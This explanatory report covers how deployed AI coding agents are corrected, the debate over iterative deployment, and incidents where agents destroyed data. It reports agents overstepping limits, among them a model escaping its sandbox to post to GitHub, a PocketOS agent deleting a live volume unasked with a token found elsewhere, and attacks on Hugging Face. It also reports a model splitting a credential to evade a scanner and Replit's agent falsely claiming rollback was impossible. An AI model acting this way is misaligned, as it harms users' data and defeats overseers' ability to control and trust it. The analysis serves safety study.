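# Correcting autonomous AI agents whose failures are delayed, compounding or irreversible

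## What does correcting a deployed agent involve?

An AI agent is a language model or other learned policy that acts through tools over many steps, together with the software that connects it to those tools. It edits files, runs commands or submits forms itself, whereas a chatbot returns text for the reader to act on. Coding agents, which write and run software, are the most familiar kind. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) date the first coding agents to about 2023 and their wide use to early 2025, when the AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualized spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025.

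Developers correct agents much as software companies have long corrected other programs. They release a version, monitor it in use and patch what breaks. This works well when failures are noticed immediately and do little lasting damage. But an agent that works unattended with access to a company's servers can fail in ways that are noticed late or cannot be undone, and in those cases the patch comes after the harm is done.

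### Inside a coding agent

The software around the model is the harness (some papers say "scaffold"). It supplies the model with context, runs its tool calls and records its state. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message with no tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

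*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) defines the harness as the agent's non-learned code, as distinct from the model. To correct an agent, a developer can edit the harness like any other program, but changing the model means training it further or replacing it.

The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code can run any command its user could run in the terminal, the text window programmers use to operate a computer. On the laptop of an engineer logged in to a cloud provider, that includes commands that create and delete servers.

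Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks a coding agent to move the shop's test system to a smaller, cheaper database. The agent finds two databases with similar names in the configuration files and picks the wrong one as the test copy. It writes and runs a script based on that mistake, and forty steps later calls the cloud provider to delete the "old" database, which holds the customers' orders. The agent's trajectory, or run, is the full sequence of its actions and observations on one task, from the first file read to the last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the trajectory from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may report that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The shop's agent might well report success even though it deleted the customers' orders.

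### Correction inside a run and between runs

The engineer could have stepped in while the agent was still working. Pressing the escape key in Claude Code cancels the running tool call. Typing a message instead lets the current calls finish, and the model receives the message before its next step. A human or a stronger model can also take over the running agent and perhaps hand it back later. Permission settings decide how often the harness pauses for human approval. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running terminal commands. In its automatic mode, a program called a classifier sorts most actions by risk and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

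Another way to correct a run is to go back and try again. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can rewind to an earlier state. But Anthropic notes in its checkpoint documentation that rewinding does not undo file changes made by shell commands, or most edits made by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a job. Checkpoints also don't cover actions on remote databases or deployments. So the engineer at the shop could use one to recover the configuration file, but not the lost orders.

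Retrying also often fails. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that rolling flagged runs back to a checkpoint and rerunning them, with fresh model calls but no other changes, recovered 16% of them. When a tool was broken, the retry returned the same broken result. Ending the run early was the useful response in those cases. An automatic cut-off stopped runs caught in a loop after 10 steps, compared with 30 without it.

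Correcting an agent during a run does not change later runs. Even if the engineer stops the agent in time, the same model with the same instructions can later make the same mistake for somebody else. To correct later runs, a developer can change the model, the prompt, the harness or the permissions. For the shop, that could mean training the model on examples of mistaken deletions, adding a rule to the prompt to confirm a database's contents before deleting it, making the harness hold every deletion until someone approves it, or giving the agent login credentials that cannot delete anything.

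The four differ in how reliably they work. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that a rule in the prompt helps in routine work but fails as the only safeguard, because other text in the context, such as a malicious web page, can override it. A check in the harness runs before every tool call, whatever the context contains. Their argument concerns high-stakes uses, and prompt changes are still useful, but developers who change only the prompt will miss much of what goes wrong. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) examined 30 open-source agents and about 57,780 records of their development, and found flaws throughout the harness. The three most flawed layers, whose flaws affected 29 of the 30 agents, include observability, which lets developers see what the agent did.

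### The observe-and-patch loop

Developers correct an agent between runs in a loop: they notice a failure in use, attribute it to a cause, change the system, and release the change to all copies. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates for one round of this loop in spring 2026. The harm in that case was poor work rather than lasting damage, and the account is the company's own.

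Anthropic had to correct three changes to Claude Code. On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut delays. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16 it added an instruction that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words. Anthropic reversed the first change on April 7, fixed the bug on April 10 and withdrew the instruction on April 20.

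Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problem. In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic writes that monitoring live systems reveals a problem only after it has reached users, and that user feedback is sparse, comes from whoever chooses to write in, and seldom explains the failure. It is not clear that other developers are better placed to detect problems. For its report on monitoring AI systems after release, the US standards agency NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for guidance on methods as basic as incident monitoring.

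Attribution was harder still because each change had reached a different share of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the bug alone, partly because two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

The repairs were small changes to a default setting, a piece of harness code and a line of the prompt, and Anthropic did not change the model. The case shows that passing tests can be weak evidence that a change is sound. The bug had passed human and automated code review as well as several layers of testing. The 25-word instruction had gone through weeks of internal testing without a visible loss, and a 3% drop appeared on one test only when a broader set was run during the investigation.

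The repairs then reached users through the same release channel as the faults. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change gets limited use before it goes further, for any change that might lower quality. These measures delay releases but can expose a bad patch while few copies have it.

### Five difficulties

Most software faults put some strain on this loop. Agents add five difficulties, and each bears on a different part of it.

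Delay, the time between a harmful action and the first sign of harm, holds up the noticing stage. If the shop's agent had deleted an archive that the accountants open once a quarter, the loop could not have started for weeks, and every other shop using the agent would have faced the same risk in the meantime. Ordinary services have a milder form of this problem. Google Cloud's examples of risks include a release that breaks a small set of requests, goes undetected for a day, and needs only a quick rollback once someone notices it.

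When failures compound, later steps build on an early error. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe an agent that makes an unverified assumption at its second step and relies on it from then on. The shop's agent went wrong when it matched a name to the wrong database. Each later step made sense given the one before, so a reviewer who looked only at the end of the run would find a correct command with the wrong target. Compounding mainly makes attribution harder, and a patch to the last step may leave the original error in place to cause a failure elsewhere.

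An action is irreversible if nobody with access to the system can undo its effects with acceptable effort and expense. A cloud provider may keep a copy of a deleted database, so the same command can be reversible for one customer and irreversible for another. The change and release stages help less when an action is irreversible, because a patch protects later users but can't recover data already lost. Agents have already deleted live company databases, so the example of the shop is plausible.

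Failures are correlated when many copies of an agent fail together because they share a model, a prompt, a tool or an input. This makes releasing a fix harder, because every copy has the same fault until the fix reaches it, and a faulty fix would reach every copy too.

Attribution can be difficult even without compounding. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out that an agent usually fills a gap with an assumption without reporting or logging it. Running the task again doesn't settle the cause either, because the model's output varies at random between runs. Gunsilius and colleagues use this variation in statistics, resetting an agent and replaying it many times to estimate how often it makes a given choice. Such replays can show the shop's developers that the agent picks the wrong database in, say, one run in fifty, but they do not by themselves show whether the fault lies in the model,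 the prompt or the way the harness displays the names. Until the developers know that, they are also guessing about what to change.

### How much harm comes before the fix

A simple product gives the scale of what a slow loop costs. Let N be the number of runs a day, p the chance that a run causes harm, D the days until someone has noticed the harm and traced it, and F the days needed to fix the fault and release the fix. Then

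expected harmful events before the fix = N × p × (D + F).

If an agent runs 100,000 times a day and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, it will cause an average of ten harmful events a day. If developers notice and trace the fault in one day and release a fix two days later, they should expect 10 × 3 = 30 events. If noticing and tracing take 30 days, they should expect 10 × 32 = 320. Releasing the fix as soon as the fault is traced would prevent 20 events in either case, which is two thirds of the harm when noticing and tracing take one day, but only about 6% when they take 30.

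The three faults in Claude Code stayed live for 34, 15 and 4 days. If each had caused ten harmful events a day, the totals would have been 340, 150 and 40.

Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, use nearly the same calculation. Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, multiplies the time to detect and repair a fault by its yearly frequency and by the share of users affected to get the expected loss per year. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, treats each factor as something engineers can improve separately, by detecting faults sooner, mitigating them faster, reducing their impact or making them rarer.

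D also depends on the other terms, because somebody has to report the harm. Suppose one harmed user in twenty complains. The first complaint then comes, on average, with the twentieth harmful event, however many runs there are. With ten events a day, that takes two days. A small deployment of 1,000 runs a day has one event every ten days at the same p, so the first complaint takes 200 days on average. One complaint is rarely enough to identify a failure, as Anthropic's difficulty in telling complaints from noise suggests.

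Brown warns against treating such figures as precise, since they often rest on intuition, and advises aiming for the right order of magnitude. This warning applies most of all to p. To be 95% confident that harm occurs in fewer than 1 run in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 test runs with no harm, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

The result is also only an average. If runs fail independently, an expected 30 events will usually mean between 19 and 41. If the copies share a fault that only a rare input triggers, the same average can come from a 1% chance of 3,000 events and a 99% chance of none. The sum also ignores how harmful each event is and how easily it can be repaired, so a scratch file that the user restores in a minute counts as much as the shop's lost orders.

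## Why do some rely on correction after deployment, and why do others object?

Some developers and researchers argue that releasing an imperfect agent, watching it and patching it makes later agents safer, because people find out how a system fails mainly by using it. They weigh this benefit against the harm done before a fix. Others answer that the approach works only as long as each failure leaves somebody able to put things right.

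### Learning from release

This policy is called iterative deployment, and its best-known defence is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in one jump. If it does, we can learn little about the dangerous system from present ones, and it makes sense to treat present ones with more caution than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI did so when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, OpenAI writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because if the next system resembles the current one, the best way to prepare for it is to watch the current one in use.

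The argument also holds only if theory and laboratory tests cannot predict every failure, and if what is learned is worth the harm done in the meantime. OpenAI qualifies the second point, saying that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that it may limit a risky model to trusted users or release only tools the model has made.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) goes further and does not leave the worst harms to correction after deployment. The company prepares in advance for a capability when the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Its list includes biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a model that reaches the framework's "High" level in such a category must have safeguards before release. The online shop's lost orders are irremediable too, but they are hardly severe on this scale,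 so that kind of damage is still left to correction after deployment.

Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the 2025 post put the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The post does say that mitigation should start before a risk does harm, so Brundage's complaint is about emphasis. The emphasis matters when damage shows late, because nobody will then have evidence of immediate danger.

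OpenAI offered evidence for its policy in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its staff had begun using a model built to work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that tests before deployment had not caught. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to the workplace chat service Slack, but the task's instructions asked for a submission to the public code site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox meant to keep it off the outside network, then made the public submission. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

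OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the run. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

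That is a fair reading, but the case was a favourable one. The users were OpenAI's own staff, access was limited, and the company was watching, so few runs took place before somebody noticed. Even so, OpenAI could not undo all the effects. It quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

### Absorbing the damage

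In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by considering how society adopts technology. They expect AI to spread as earlier technologies did, slowly and through institutions that already handle risk. Since nobody can reliably work out the risks of an AI system before its release, they favour resilience, a concept they take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. This involves acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. Their examples include early-warning systems, duties to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

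They argue that sudden catastrophe is unlikely because organisations give a system control of anything consequential only after it has performed reliably somewhere less critical. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, and its owners shut it down and redesign it long before anyone lets it run a factory.

Some who rely on correction after deployment also argue that carelessness is bad for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety record and the most success, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe safety contributed to these outcomes. But they give social media as a counterexample, since researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused, and neither the market nor regulators corrected the companies quickly.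 They attribute the difference partly to the fact that a car crash is easy to trace to the car. An agent that makes a wrong assumption early in a run and does damage much later may be closer to the social media case.

Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, resilience, combines patching with circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold, access to only the resources a task needs, and designs that make state-changing actions reversible. They reject human approval of every action because either the reviewer ends up approving actions without scrutiny or a less careful competitor wins the business. They concede that a misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and that when many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit its weaknesses in all of them. They propose preventing such concentration. Their argument does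 not cover military AI.

The case for correction after deployment depends heavily on slow adoption, which gives everyone time to notice failures and respond. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no examples of rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Spending on AI coding applications has risen steeply since then, which gives some reason to doubt that adoption is slow, though spending does not show how many of those agents can delete a customer's database.

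*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to them, argues that although impacts may well arrive gradually at first, this doesn't imply that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

### What both arguments assume

Both arguments depend on failures appearing first in small forms. The GitHub episode can support either side. Watching earlier models would not have revealed the risk of a sandbox breakout, because those models stopped trying. But when the new model did break out, the result was an unauthorised submission to a contest, which is about as mild as such a failure could be.

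Someone must also notice the small failure. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential. Each step looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI caught this because it had the model's reasoning and comments, which explicitly described what the model was doing. A customer who saw only the finished work would probably have missed it.

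Finally, correction after deployment requires that someone can recover from the damage, and it matters who. If an agent deletes one shop's orders, that shop may close, while society carries on and other shops get a patched agent. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about society, so their argument can be right even if the shop never recovers.

### When no single decision matters much

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when continued correction is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires, among other things, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

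When each mistake does little harm, developers need not foresee rare or tricky situations. If the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, the developers train it on what went wrong, and it adapts. The system does little harm overall while it adapts.

Christiano's formal version has two quantities. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, assuming the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. Over T decisions, the goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, within

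a constant × ρ × k × √T.

The total permitted loss grows with the square root of T, so the permitted loss per decision shrinks as T rises. Suppose the constant is 1, a mistake costs at most $10 and training lags 100 decisions behind. After 100 million decisions, the permitted loss is $10 million, or ten cents a decision. If one decision can delete a database worth $100,000, the permitted loss rises to $1,000 a decision, and bringing it down to ten cents would take ten quadrillion decisions. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless to the shop. Latency increases the permitted loss, as delay does in the earlier sum, because k counts the decisions the system makes before it is corrected.

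The argument for the bound measures, at each step, how much less valuable the system's choice is than an aligned system's choice, assuming good behaviour from then on in both cases. These differences add up exactly to the total loss, so training that keeps them small keeps the total small. A proof exists for convex problems, in which the training method cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar there.

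Christiano also assumes at first that developers can score each decision correctly, then admits that they can't, partly because it may take years to learn which choice was best. Delay is therefore a problem even when each decision is low-stakes. Small failures can also add up, and he warns that things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

Christiano defined the low-stakes setting to get a cleaner research problem, and he treated handling catastrophes as the other half of alignment. He did not claim that real deployments are low-stakes. By his definition, an agent permitted to do something irreversible and expensive falls outside the setting where online training suffices, which gives critics a precise objection to relying on patches. Learning theorists separately study what an agent can do when a single mistake cannot be undone.

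Defenders of correction can reply that design partly determines the stakes. Giving the shop's agent a login that cannot delete anything lowers ρ, and retraining or patching sooner lowers k. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend much the same controls. This reply works well for many office tasks, but it gets weaker as customers want agents to do the things that make them dangerous, such as administering live servers. It also depends on the controls working even if the system looks for gaps in them.

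### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of caution about advanced AI, made the more drastic objection in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He supposes that at some level of capability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. Developers can study failures below that level and try again, but at that level alignment has to work on the "first critical try" because no one would survive a failure. They must also develop their methods on weaker systems, then trust those methods in very different conditions, where new problems may appear. Yudkowsky does not say that alignment is impossible in principle. He argues that people usually solve hard technical problems through repeated failure, and that here they could not learn from the last and most informative failure.

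A shop whose database is deleted gets no second try with its orders, just as humanity gets no second try in Yudkowsky's scenario. But other shops and the developer can learn from the shop's loss. In Yudkowsky's scenario nobody survives to learn, which is why he gives so little weight to the lessons of smaller accidents.

The best answer is that there will be no single sharp step from safe to fatal. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change the world, and argue that people can keep even a very capable system from gaining much power. If organisations extend access in stages, they can survive a failure at any stage. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system might behave well under test and badly later, and that leading models have already shown some deception. But they regard this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages,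 such as the ability to examine a system's internals.

The sandbox escape at OpenAI shows the weak point in this answer. OpenAI had decided what access to give the model, but the model gained more by finding a vulnerability. The company found out, though, and the consequences were small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. One case cannot show whether developers would also have time to react to a much more capable model.

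### How developers' positions moved in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out unauthorised attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would not start its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, until it had more evidence of alignment.

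In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention could keep up. His reasons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that a more capable version of the Hugging Face agents could do far more damage. He warned that misaligned agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses within six to twelve months.

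Amodei still wants to learn from existing systems. He calls them a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong, and thinks that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But he doubts that developers can learn fast enough at the current pace. He proposes outside evaluators with access like an employee's, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

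On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* moved the burden of proof by calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, and safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face.

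The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a second employee must write a dissenting report, any senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. This nearly reverses the presumption that Brundage criticised. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment, which is where a customer's agent would cause harm.

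OpenAI extended the idea in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), under which a model needs a safety review before employees can use it outside research, and another before public release. The company acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It also acknowledged that the new requirements, training pauses and a shelved model slowed releases.

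The same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, including whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but disputed that careful operation with moderate caution would be enough for much stronger ones.

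By December Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before a model crossed each threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. This finding matters for correction after deployment, which assumes that somebody will notice a failure. Altman and Brockman also wrote that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it far exceeded human understanding. They did not specify who would enforce the limits.

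These are companies' statements about their own conduct, and most concern the strongest models. Both companies still learn from use, but they now say they need some evidence of safety before taking the next step.

### The premises in dispute

Those who rely on correction after deployment need the following claims to be true, at least for the systems they release. Their critics doubt one or more of them.

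- Serious failures appear first in milder forms, in systems or settings where they do little harm.
- Someone notices those milder failures and traces their cause before the same fault does serious damage.
- No single action, and no set of actions taken before a fix arrives, costs more than the people affected can bear.
- Lessons from one model still hold for the next, more capable one.
- Organisations withhold dangerous access until an agent has proved reliable, even when competitors do not, and the agent cannot obtain that access by itself.
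- No level of capability exists at which one failure would end the chance to correct any others.

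## What happened when agents did lasting damage?

The online shop and its lost orders are invented, but agents have done much the same to real companies. In the best-documented cases, the agent deleted the data in seconds or minutes, and the victim knew about it soon afterwards. Recovery varied far more, depending on whether there were copies of the data that the agent had not reached and whether anyone who knew about those copies got involved.

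### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software companies, was building an app on Replit. Replit is a platform where users describe the software they want and an AI agent writes and runs it. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes the magazine Fast Company as reporting that Lemkin had spent nine days working with the agent on an interface to a database of business contacts. He then told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should change nothing. When he returned to the project, the records were gone.

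SaaStr says it lost 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,190 company profiles. The agent queried the database, got empty results and then ran destructive commands. Lemkin had assumed that the preview version of the app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version, so a command issued during development could reach real data. He had also warned the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The warnings were only text, and SaaStr writes that Replit's design gave users no way to enforce a freeze.

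The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, because it had destroyed every version. Replit rollbacks cover database changes as well as code, according to documentation quoted in The Stack (2025). Lemkin tried one and posted on July 18 that it had worked, in a message reproduced by LatestLY (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both may be right, since Lemkin's post suggests that he used Replit's rollback.

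The agent's false claim that nothing could be done could have done more damage than the deletion, because Lemkin would have lost data he could restore if he had believed it. SaaStr attributes the error to the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation on backups. Lemkin told Fortune that the agent would have deleted the data even if he had known the tool better, but that he would have challenged its claim.

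The agent's explanations of its own conduct deserve the same caution. In answers quoted by Tom's Hardware, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and it scored itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes. The agent generated these answers afterward, in reply to an angry user's questions, and they are not a log of what produced the command. Developers who want to fix the cause need the trajectory itself.

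Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable on July 20 and said his team had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on July 24 that the feature was in public beta. Replit also made restoring easier, gave the agent access to the documentation and promised a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases are the stronger remedy because they limit the damage even when the agent ignores an instruction. Replit's current documentation still describes live and development databases that run on different infrastructure.

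### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane describes how a routine task on the company's test system ended in the loss of its live database.

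The agent found that a login credential did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave authority over the whole Railway account. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single command, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

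When he asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked. As in Lemkin's case, the reply is weak evidence about the cause. The command and the extent of the token's access are better established, because Railway confirms both. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab adds that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program took effect immediately.

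Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so Crane believed that they were gone too. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

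### When the deletion happened, and whether the data came back

Accounts disagree on the date of the deletion, but Crane's post places it on Friday, April 24. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post to April 25, and in it Crane writes that the agent deleted the database "yesterday afternoon" and refers to a Friday. Leib also calls Sunday, April 26, the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

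The accounts also differ on how much data was lost. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, is dated April 27 and reports significant data loss. That matches what Crane knew when he wrote his post, but by the night of April 26 he had announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has everything back. Crane and Railway had been in open conflict a day earlier, so their agreement is good evidence that the data was recovered.

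Railway could do this because it keeps a second set of backups at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure, whether or not the customer has set up any. The deletion command had also made the backups look unavailable in the customer's view of the account. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. But Crane had reported the deletion publicly within ten minutes, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. In the meantime, Crane got his customers working again from the old backup, but they went without their recent data for about two days.

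The deletion was reversible, but only by people at another company, and for two days Crane did not know whether they would succeed. On Saturday his customers rebuilt bookings by hand, which shows that even a reversible deletion can do lasting harm if the right person hears about it late.

Another Railway customer had fared worse eleven days earlier. In a forum post of April 13, *Postgres volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) described having two volumes attached at the same location and deleting the wrong one with the same command. The post does not mention an agent, so this was probably a human mistake. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The reply did not mention the disaster backups, so it is unclear whether anyone tried them.

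This matters for the observe-and-patch loop because Railway had a report of the hazard before an agent touched PocketOS's data, and its employee treated the behaviour as documented. The company changed the behaviour within days of Crane's post, which drew millions of views. Cooper says the platform improvements were already in development, which may well be true, but the post seems at least to have sped up this one.

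Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion sent by a program, as a reply in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms. It also delays deleting backups and has promised to make clearer what each token can do. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the accident.

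### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had destroyed a project for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer has since deleted the post, but press accounts preserve many of its details. The agent was supposed to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing.

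The project's own script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a script to delete the old copy, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. That copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, and these pointed to the live project. The script followed them and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

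The script did contain a safeguard. According to Volný's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, it was meant to stop the deletion from following symbolic links, which point to other locations as junctions do, but which Windows handles differently. TechRadar describes a guard that covered the junction folders but not the folders nested inside them. In both accounts, the agent's code guarded against the general danger but not the form it took on this machine. Printing a list of the files due for deletion before running the script would have shown more than seven times as many files as the mirror contained.

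The script also deleted the developer's history of earlier versions. Git, the program that recorded them, keeps its data in a hidden folder inside the project. The script deleted the parts of that folder that hold the files' contents, leaving an index of 7,221 file paths. The developer admitted to not having properly used GitHub, which would have kept a copy on another company's servers. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and Windows' own stored copies, but TechRadar describes the files as gone.

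The agent reported this failure itself. It told the developer to stop and read, said it had broken something, and described what it had deleted. This was much better behaviour than that of Replit's agent, which gave a false account of the recovery options. Quick and honest reporting helps when someone can still repair the damage, but here it made no difference to the outcome because the developer had no copy left to restore.

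Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from the month before that shows how useful scattered copies are. Sebastien Guillemot, a software developer, wanted a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. The model first checked its work with a second instance of itself. Anthropic's harness flagged the task as risky and switched to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8, which ran a test to confirm that the script would refuse to delete the user's home directory.

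The script passed the test, but the test ended with its own cleanup step, which used the same variable name for the directory to clear as the test had used for the directory to protect. The cleanup therefore deleted Guillemot's home directory, about 700 gigabytes including a week's work, before he could stop it. He had no daily backup, but he rebuilt most of the data from Git, the records of the Nix package manager and logs of his sessions with agents.

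Tom's Hardware suspects that the switch to a weaker model contributed, since a stronger one might have caught the clash of names, but nobody ran the stronger model on the same test to find out. The clash is an ordinary programming error that people also make. It was serious because the test ran with permission to delete the real directory.

### Damage that nobody saw for weeks

Deleted files tend to be noticed because somebody opens the app and finds it empty. Unauthorized access can be harder to notice because everything continues to work after an agent reads files it should not have read or enters a system without permission.

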